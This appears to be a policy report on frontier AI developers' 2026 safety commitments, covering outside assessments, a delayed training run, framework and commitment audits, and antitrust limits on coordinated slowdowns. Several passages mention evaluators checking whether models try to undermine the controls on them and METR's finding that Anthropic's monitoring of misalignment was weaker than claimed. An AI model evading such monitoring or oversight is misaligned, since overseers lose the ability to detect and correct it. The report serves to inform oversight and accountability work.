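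OpenAI took 65 days to announce its arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit.

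These are real assessments by capable organisations, and no law forced OpenAI to allow them, but they are narrower than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees they talk to. It also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

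ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly meet those commitments, and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI had copied a rival's ambitious promise in September but was now measuring itself against the accord's milder one. That doesn't prove that the accord caused the retreat. The difficulties of real access may have become clear only when lawyers and security staff began to work out the details. The pilot could also still expand.

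California sued OpenAI shortly before the announcement and cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents. The lawsuit may have influenced when OpenAI announced its plans, but it can't have prompted them, because Reuters had reported in October that OpenAI was already negotiating over what outside reviewers could publish.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

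Anthropic's delay came at most 80 days after OpenAI paused its work on Astra, although the companies' announcements were 115 days apart. Before its announcement, Anthropic had disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches found a passage there in which the company said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. The passage doesn't give the exact date of the decision.

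The dates alone don't show whether one company imitated the other or each decided independently. OpenAI had just had a serious incident and had worrying test results for a particular model, which together are enough to explain its pause. Anthropic's reasons were more general, and its executives had been calling for a slower pace since the summer. Outside pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's delay, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither company made its restraint conditional on what its rivals did, so there is no sign of an agreement.

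Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. But it may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks if most of the work that leads to them continues in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods on a smaller scale, and a run that starts in January can use what they have learned by then.

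Tech Trenches objects for a different reason: nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post accepts that the company postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the postponement had not yet kept it from releasing a product.

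Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. In the strict-or-loose game, being strict alone is the worst outcome for a developer, so investors who believed this should have sold. But an index provider added the company to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors approved. The announcement is only a few days old, so it is too early to say whether other developers will delay training.

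### Looser rules on military use

The history of military use suggests that developers loosen their rules together as well as tighten them. Theories of reputation and public pressure would explain the tightening better than the loosening. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a narrower ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. The Intercept reported the change two days later.

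Anthropic came next in June 2024, when it described exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for purposes such as analysing foreign intelligence. It kept its ban on using Claude to design weapons. On 4 November Meta made an exception to its general ban on military use, opening its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. Google followed on 4 February 2025, when it dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

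These four changes took nearly 13 months, while safety frameworks took 17 months to spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In this small sample, developers loosened their written policies about as fast as they had tightened them. Promises of future access spread faster in 2026, but they take less work than a new policy that staff have to apply.

Three of the four explanations fit part of the record, but there is no evidence for the fourth, agreement. Google's announcement referred to global competition for leadership in AI, which all the companies faced. Meta acted three days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had built a tool on Llama, so it may have wanted to show that its models also served the United States. The American military was also a large potential customer. By July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each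 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Rivalry probably added to this demand. Once one developer could sell to the military, a ban on military sales cost the others more, because a competitor would win the contracts they gave up.

The dates of permissive moves are less reliable than those of cautious ones. Companies want credit for adopting stricter rules, so they announce them the same day, but they have a reason to loosen rules quietly, as OpenAI did. Outsiders then learn the date only if someone compares the old text with the new. Some of these changes may never have reached the press, so the record probably makes developers look more cautious than they are.

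### What a few cases can show

Anthropic or OpenAI went first in all four company-led moves of 2026. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the others wait for these two. If each of the five developers had been equally likely to go first each time, one or two companies would still have gone first in all four moves 23 percent of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell some of the most capable models, so they tend to meet new dangers before anyone else, and journalists write about them more.

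The cases aren't independent either. The Hugging Face break-in led to the July disclosures and OpenAI's August pauses, was a reason Amodei gave for his September essay, and influenced the accord's clause about hacking. It makes more sense to treat July to September as one long episode than as four separate tests of the same theory. A shock at one company started it, imitation shaped one of the promises, and the White House turned a weaker version into a joint text.

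OpenAI stopped some of its work in August, and Anthropic delayed a training run without asking its rivals to do the same. Both companies survived, and Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record between the two slowdowns. These cases contradict the employees' petition's claim that no laboratory could slow down by itself. The claim may still be true of longer pauses, because these lasted weeks or months and each company remained free to end its own.

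The number of companies that have adopted a practice depends heavily on what counts as adoption. By the end of September 2026, within three weeks of Amodei's essay, all five frontier developers had promised some form of outside assessment. By the middle of November, two of them had named evaluators who would work on their premises, and only Anthropic had reported giving evaluators, six people in all, access close to an employee's.

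Announcements can also come well after the decisions they describe. OpenAI gave METR's staff access before Altman promised anything, and Anthropic decided to delay its training run more than a month before the essay that made the delay famous. Dating both decisions by the chief executives' statements would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on outside access and well behind it on holding back a model. Legal filings are often a better guide because a company has less freedom to choose when it files and can face penalties for false statements.

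## Audits of what companies promise and what they do

A company's safety promises may be unreliable either because it promised very little or because it doesn't do what it promised. For example, a developer that has said only that it may consider a pause can keep training a dangerous model without breaking its word, while one that promised a yearly outside review breaks its word by missing one. Most researchers have studied either the promises or the conduct, so seeing both requires several audits.

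### How much the frameworks promise

The most detailed assessment of the written promises comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve published frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0 percent if it ignored the subject to 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

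Total scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The assessment holds companies to the practices of much older industries, so comparing them with each other is more revealing than the scores alone. A company that matched the best score among the twelve on each criterion would get 54 percent, three times the median. The table gives the same comparison for the four parts of the assessment.

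| Part of risk management | Median | Best company | Matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identification (which dangers to look for) | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis (how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it) | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

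The six companies whose frameworks contained all nine elements on METR's list scored only 18 to 34 percent in SaferAI's assessment. METR checked whether an element was present, while SaferAI also judged how firm and detailed it was. Companies therefore widely adopted the general form of a framework, but often not the best practices. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for their rules on deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But only G42 had a dedicated management committee for risk, and only Anthropic scheduled its tests by both calendar time and increases in computing power.

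The 54 percent figure also gives a rough idea of how much the companies copied each other. If all twelve had published the same text, matching the best of them would add nothing, and the figure would be 18 percent. If each company instead had an independent 18 percent chance of fully adopting each practice, the chance that all twelve would leave out a given practice would be 0.82¹², or 9 percent, so the figure would be about 91 percent. The actual figure is halfway between these two, which is consistent with partial copying but could also mean that nobody knows how to carry out some of the practices.

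Companies outside the five frontier developers scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria. Imitators looking for information tend to follow large, successful firms, so a good idea in the framework of Naver, a Korean internet company, may go unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues suggest another possibility, that ambitious promises are easier to publish for a company whose models are unlikely to test them.

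The gap is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest. Banks have long employed risk officers and internal auditors, and a developer could hire both without any scientific breakthrough. Yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies aren't using good governance practices that already exist, whereas good practices for risk analysis may still need to be developed.

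The White House accord of September 2026, a joint text that the government arranged, dealt with part of this gap. It requires an external assessor, whereas Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each scored 10 percent for external audits. It also requires an independent board committee, for which OpenAI was the only frontier developer to have scored above 25 percent. Three years of companies imitating one another had not put these requirements in writing.

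### Risk measured against competitors

Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to what their competitors do. When one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops as well. Anthropic and OpenAI had competitor clauses, and Meta and Google DeepMind had less obvious versions. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision let the company justify a release by arguing that its model would add little to the risk from competitors' models.

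Such rules can let the danger grow even if no company is careless. Suppose each developer will release a model if it adds no more than 5 percent to the danger from models that are already available. After 15 releases, the danger could have doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08) without any developer breaking its rule. A fixed limit would prevent this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, objects that fixed limits could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a fair objection to one company adopting a limit alone, and it is also a reason for all of them to adopt the same fixed limit.

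Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on its assessment, and both weakened parts of the text. xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards in its February 2025 draft but dropped the promise in the August version. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new one referred only to acceleration from "historical rates" and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The same revision added manipulation and misalignment to the list of dangers.

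Neither company published clear reasons for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or were giving themselves more freedom. The law may have played a part. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so any company that expects such a law has a reason to publish fewer commitments. But there is no evidence that this motivated either company.

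Scores based on documents can give an incomplete picture of what a company does. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports Google DeepMind's complaint that an earlier round of SaferAI's scores left out some of its safety work. The complaint has some merit. SaferAI's scores are 21 percent for Meta's framework and 20 for Google DeepMind's, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard also based on other evidence, Google DeepMind has 20 percent and Meta has 5.

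Companies also earn points for having a process, whether or not the process is any good. A developer can get them for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

### Whether companies kept their word to the White House

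Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, long enough ago to check whether they have kept them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

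The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average is somewhat inflated because four of the indicators concern marking AI-generated sound and images, and the eight companies that made no models that generate sound or images got all four points automatically. Without these indicators, the average would be about 47 percent.

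The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17 percent. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent in one place, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of two thirds. Some of the zeros mean little, because the promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, while Meta had published those of its main models and some other signatories hardly developed models.

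A zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough published evidence, so it also doesn't prove a breach. Suppose half of the signatories protect their weights properly, and 40 percent of those publish some details while the rest stay silent to avoid helping thieves. If the signatories with poor protection publish nothing, a company that has published nothing would still have a 38 percent chance of keeping its promise.

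For other promises, a lack of public information is stronger evidence that a company broke them. Public reporting was one of the eight commitments, so a company that published nothing had broken it. Signatories also promised to reward outsiders for finding faults, which a company could hardly do without publicizing the scheme. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average score was 34 percent.

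The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed companies' behaviour. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers.

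### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 percent compared with about 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies keep their commitments. One indicator also gave members a point for belonging to a body that shared information about risks, but that point accounts for only about 3 of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

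Size is a weaker explanation. Large companies can afford staff to document their safety work, but Apple came last and Nvidia scored only 50 percent. Selection is a more convincing explanation, because the Forum is for companies that build frontier models, and the White House wrote the commitments mainly with those companies in mind. All six members signed in the first round, so they may have promised things they were already doing or planning.

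The seventh company in that round, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37 percent. This suggests that signing early isn't enough, though one company is very little evidence. Amazon and Meta could provide a better test, because they joined the Forum ten months after the four founders. They had the lowest scores of the six, which might be because they were newer members or because they cared less about safety from the start. Their scores from before they joined would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues assessed each company only once.

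Forum members don't lead on every kind of openness. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports the latest results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on what they disclose about their main models. IBM, which isn't a member, scored 95 out of 100, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers added questions and companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Companies became less open about their training data and computing power, which the White House commitments hardly mention.

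### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The promise companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit is easier to check but a weak test, because each company only had to publish a framework of the right kind. Cohere kept its promise with a framework that scored 8 percent. Stelling and colleagues list Inflection, which had also signed the White House commitments, among the signatories that published nothing.

The Future of Life Institute includes the Seoul promises among the 37 indicators in its AI Safety Index, which grades promises and conduct together. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the frontier developers' results alongside their scores in the other two audits.

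| Developer | Safety framework | White House promises | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | F |

The three audits rank companies similarly, but they aren't independent. All three rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that discloses a lot does well in each. The Index's four indicators for safety frameworks also have the same names as the four parts of the SaferAI assessment. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so small differences between grades mean little.

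Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the Index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. This is true of the pledges to pause, which four of the five frontier developers had weakened or dropped, but less true of the overall scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 4.3. In December, Anthropic scored 2.67 and Google DeepMind 2.08, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). By July, their scores were 2.66 and 2.01. Over the same period, Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The experts' evidence ended in early June, so the Index does not cover the Hugging Face break-in or the promises that followed it.

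### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewers who see unpublished material can assess a company's conduct more directly. METR has published three reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic's own policy now requires it to produce. The first, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covered the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match (METR, 2026).

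Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

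For this review, METR relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication. It did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. Even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published. But Anthropic did let METR publish a very critical one, so it can't have been using the veto to suppress everything unwelcome.

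METR had much more access for the third review, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic writes the threshold, can revise it, and makes the first judgment on whether a model has crossed it. In a borderline case like this, that judgment could be affected by the pressure Karnofsky described to conclude that a model is still below a threshold.

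METR has some independence from the companies. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it free use of their models. They add that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration it had found. These reviews don't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, because a company that allows no outside review will have no critical reviews of this kind.

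### The same shortfalls at most companies

The audits find many of the same gaps across companies. Outside pressure might work when companies could close a gap but choose not to, but when nobody knows how to close it, stricter promises won't help much until the research improves. The table sorts some of the most common gaps by whether closing them would require new research.

| Gap | How common it is | Would closing it take new research? |
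|---|---|---|
| No promise to leave outside evaluators' findings alone | All 12 frameworks score 0% | No |
| No executive risk officer | 8 of 12 frameworks score 0% | No |
| No process for finding kinds of danger that aren't on the list | All 12 frameworks score 10% or less | Partly |
| No public evidence that model weights are secure | 11 of 16 companies score 0% | Not for basic measures |
| No measurable limit on how often safeguards may fail | All 12 frameworks score 10% or less | Partly |
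| No developed measures against losing control of a model | Median score 6% | Yes |

Technical difficulty can't explain the first two rows. A company could promise in one sentence not to interfere with evaluators' findings. The promise would require no computing power, but the company would lose control over what the public learns. Anthropic kept the right to redact both of METR's autumn reviews. A strong risk officer could also delay a profitable release. Developers seem to have copied the parts of a framework that leave management in charge more readily than the parts that restrict it.

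Most companies haven't adopted these promises even on paper, so this isn't quite decoupling. There are fewer documented examples of decoupling. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on the model's tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. Grok 4 also scored above the thresholds for hacking tests in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds. Anthropic's monitoring, about which METR had doubts, may be a milder example. There are probably more, since few auditors have been able to compare a promise with internal practice.

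Technical difficulty explains the last row much better. Developers don't yet have reliable ways to show that a very capable model will stay under control, and their frameworks mostly describe research they hope to do. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave no company more than a D+ for its preparations against catastrophic loss of control and similar dangers. The October review of Anthropic also fits this explanation. Anthropic had written a long argument and shown it to critics, but METR still thought the company's methods couldn't confidently rule out misalignment.

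The rows in between are mixed. Amazon scored 74 percent for the measures in its framework to protect models from theft, while Meta scored 10 percent and xAI scored zero. Good security is therefore possible up to a point, even if no company can yet stop the most capable states from stealing its models. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework included a dedicated team effort to find new kinds of danger, so OpenAI once thought this was feasible, but the current version doesn't include it.

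Companies also sometimes do costly things they never promised. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed things Anthropic had done, from huge deals for computing power to dropping its promise to pause. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology questions very strictly. An audit of frameworks would record the dropped promise but not the delay. But outsiders could not have counted on the delay, and Anthropic could have ended it without breaking a promise.

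Gaps matter more when companies share them. If only one developer lacked a process for finding new kinds of danger, another might notice a danger first and warn the rest. None of the five frontier developers has promised such a process in any detail, so all of them could miss the same danger.

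## Competition law, joint standards bodies and the firms left outside

Developers could close some of their shared gaps in safety and governance more easily by acting together. A company that promised alone not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings might suffer from a bad report while its rivals kept theirs quiet. A joint promise would remove that disadvantage. But while each company could usually take such a step legally by itself, competitors that make promises to one another about their products risk breaking American antitrust law, even when their purpose is safety.

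### Parallel conduct and agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. All three words describe an agreement, so rivals don't violate Section 1 just by behaving alike. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could lawfully each test new models for two months because each expects the other to do so, but if they promised each other to do it, a court could examine the promise.

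The leading case on this difference is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers accused the big regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that none of the companies had seriously tried to compete in a neighbour's region. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour isn't enough, even when each firm knows what the others are doing, and that a complaint must contain facts suggesting that the firms agreed. Each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. The complaint failed even though it quoted one chief executive's remark that competing in another company's territory might be profitable but wouldn't be right.

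An agreement doesn't have to be written down, though. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain asked eight film distributors by letter to make cheaper cinemas charge more for tickets. Each letter named all eight. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that it was enough for an agreement that each knew of the invitation to act together and went along with it. A public invitation from one AI company, followed by public replies from its rivals, would fall somewhere between these two cases.

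Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

### Copying, sharing and slowing down

Copying a rival's published policy carries the least legal risk of the three. If Google DeepMind reads OpenAI's safety framework and adopts its thresholds, the two companies have not made an agreement. Competitor clauses carry more risk. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards if all of them have strong ones is a unilateral policy. But if four rivals discussed the clause with Anthropic and then published the same one, a plaintiff could present the five documents as an exchange of assurances.

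Companies can also share much safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that warnings about model flaws, misuse and incidents resemble such sharing, whereas discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of innovation come closer to restricting competition. For example, OpenAI could tell Google that a certain trick makes chatbots explain how to grow a pathogen. It would take a greater legal risk if it added that it would delay its next model until March to fix the problem.

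A safety warning may also contain competitively sensitive information, because a developer can't describe an unreleased model's hacking skills without revealing how good the model is. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared regulators. The companies may equally have wanted to protect their trade secrets.

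An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk because it looks like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, which would stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds.

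The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. It is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a court could find an agreement to pause signed by all of them illegal per se. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also help to prove an agreement. In the strict-or-loose game, a developer needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would show restraint before it would do the same. Notification duties, inspections and penalties for cheating could give it that confidence, but they would also be the plaintiffs' best evidence of an agreement.

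A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company would have to spend years in court to find out, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused.

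Competition law therefore leaves developers mainly with unspoken restraint, which failed in laboratory experiments with groups of four or five firms. Talking might help developers hold back together, but discussing pace exposes them to legal risk.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, saw no need for one. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports him saying that the three companies had already been discussing safety for several weeks. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Lehane was speaking of cooperation on safety, much of which is probably lawful, while Amodei's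 plan also included common limits on the rate of progress, which probably aren't lawful without government help.

On 18 September, three days after Lehane's remarks, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They allege harm to people who pay for the companies' products (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

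*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, because Amodei openly invited his rivals to act together. But the film distributors in that case all imposed similar terms, whereas the AI executives' public replies set no common pace or date, and Elon Musk doubted that research would slow. Anthropic released a new model four days after the plaintiffs filed. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, but consumers seeking damages must show that it hurt them. Whatever its merits, the case gives executives a reason to discuss safety in private or not at all, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell agreement from imitation.

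The US Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He was considering updating the cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI and said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one by 17 September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

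The two agencies were already rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had withdrawn the 2000 version in December 2024. Ferguson voted against withdrawing it, so he may be willing to give companies clearer rules even though he distrusts exemptions.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One doubted that the engineers' case allows the agencies to weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that is right, guidance could reassure companies that want to share warnings but couldn't make an agreed slowdown legal. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general and would not have prevented the September lawsuit, though judges may find it persuasive.

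Congress has two precedents for going further. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act subjects joint research to the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. That act does not cover agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger.

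### From the Frontier Model Forum to a standards authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, but xAI never did. The Forum circulates guidance and warnings about threats, but it doesn't license models or punish members that break their promises.

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a stronger body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026. AI companies would fund it and the American government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would volunteer their frontier models for tests of cyber, biological and deception risks up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass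 them before deployment in the United States. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to start-ups or academic systems.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day or so. Amodei had called for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. The government didn't take up either plan. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator but dropped it after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

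OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three companies were working on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that they would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and planned for it to:

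- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources for all the tests frontier models need. The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, reports conflict on whether it has started, so it is best treated as a plan.

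Both proposals are modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the authority that Stan (2026) described in September in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
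| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market once testing is compulsory | Not announced |
| Government oversight | A federal agency approves rules and reviews penalties | Backing from Washington | None |

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't deal with the public, so even a small firm takes FINRA's inspectors seriously. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA closely, and in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. By contrast, a developer that left the planned authority could keep selling its models. The authority has not announced the kind of sanctions or legal backing that probably explain the nuclear operators' better record.

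Government supervision also protects a self-regulator from antitrust lawsuits. Fixing prices is normally illegal, but in 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions stand because the SEC had the power to supervise them. An authority with no government oversight couldn't use this defence. Its members could face the same claim as the defendants in the September lawsuit if it asked them to delay certain models.

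### The charge that the leaders are forming a cartel

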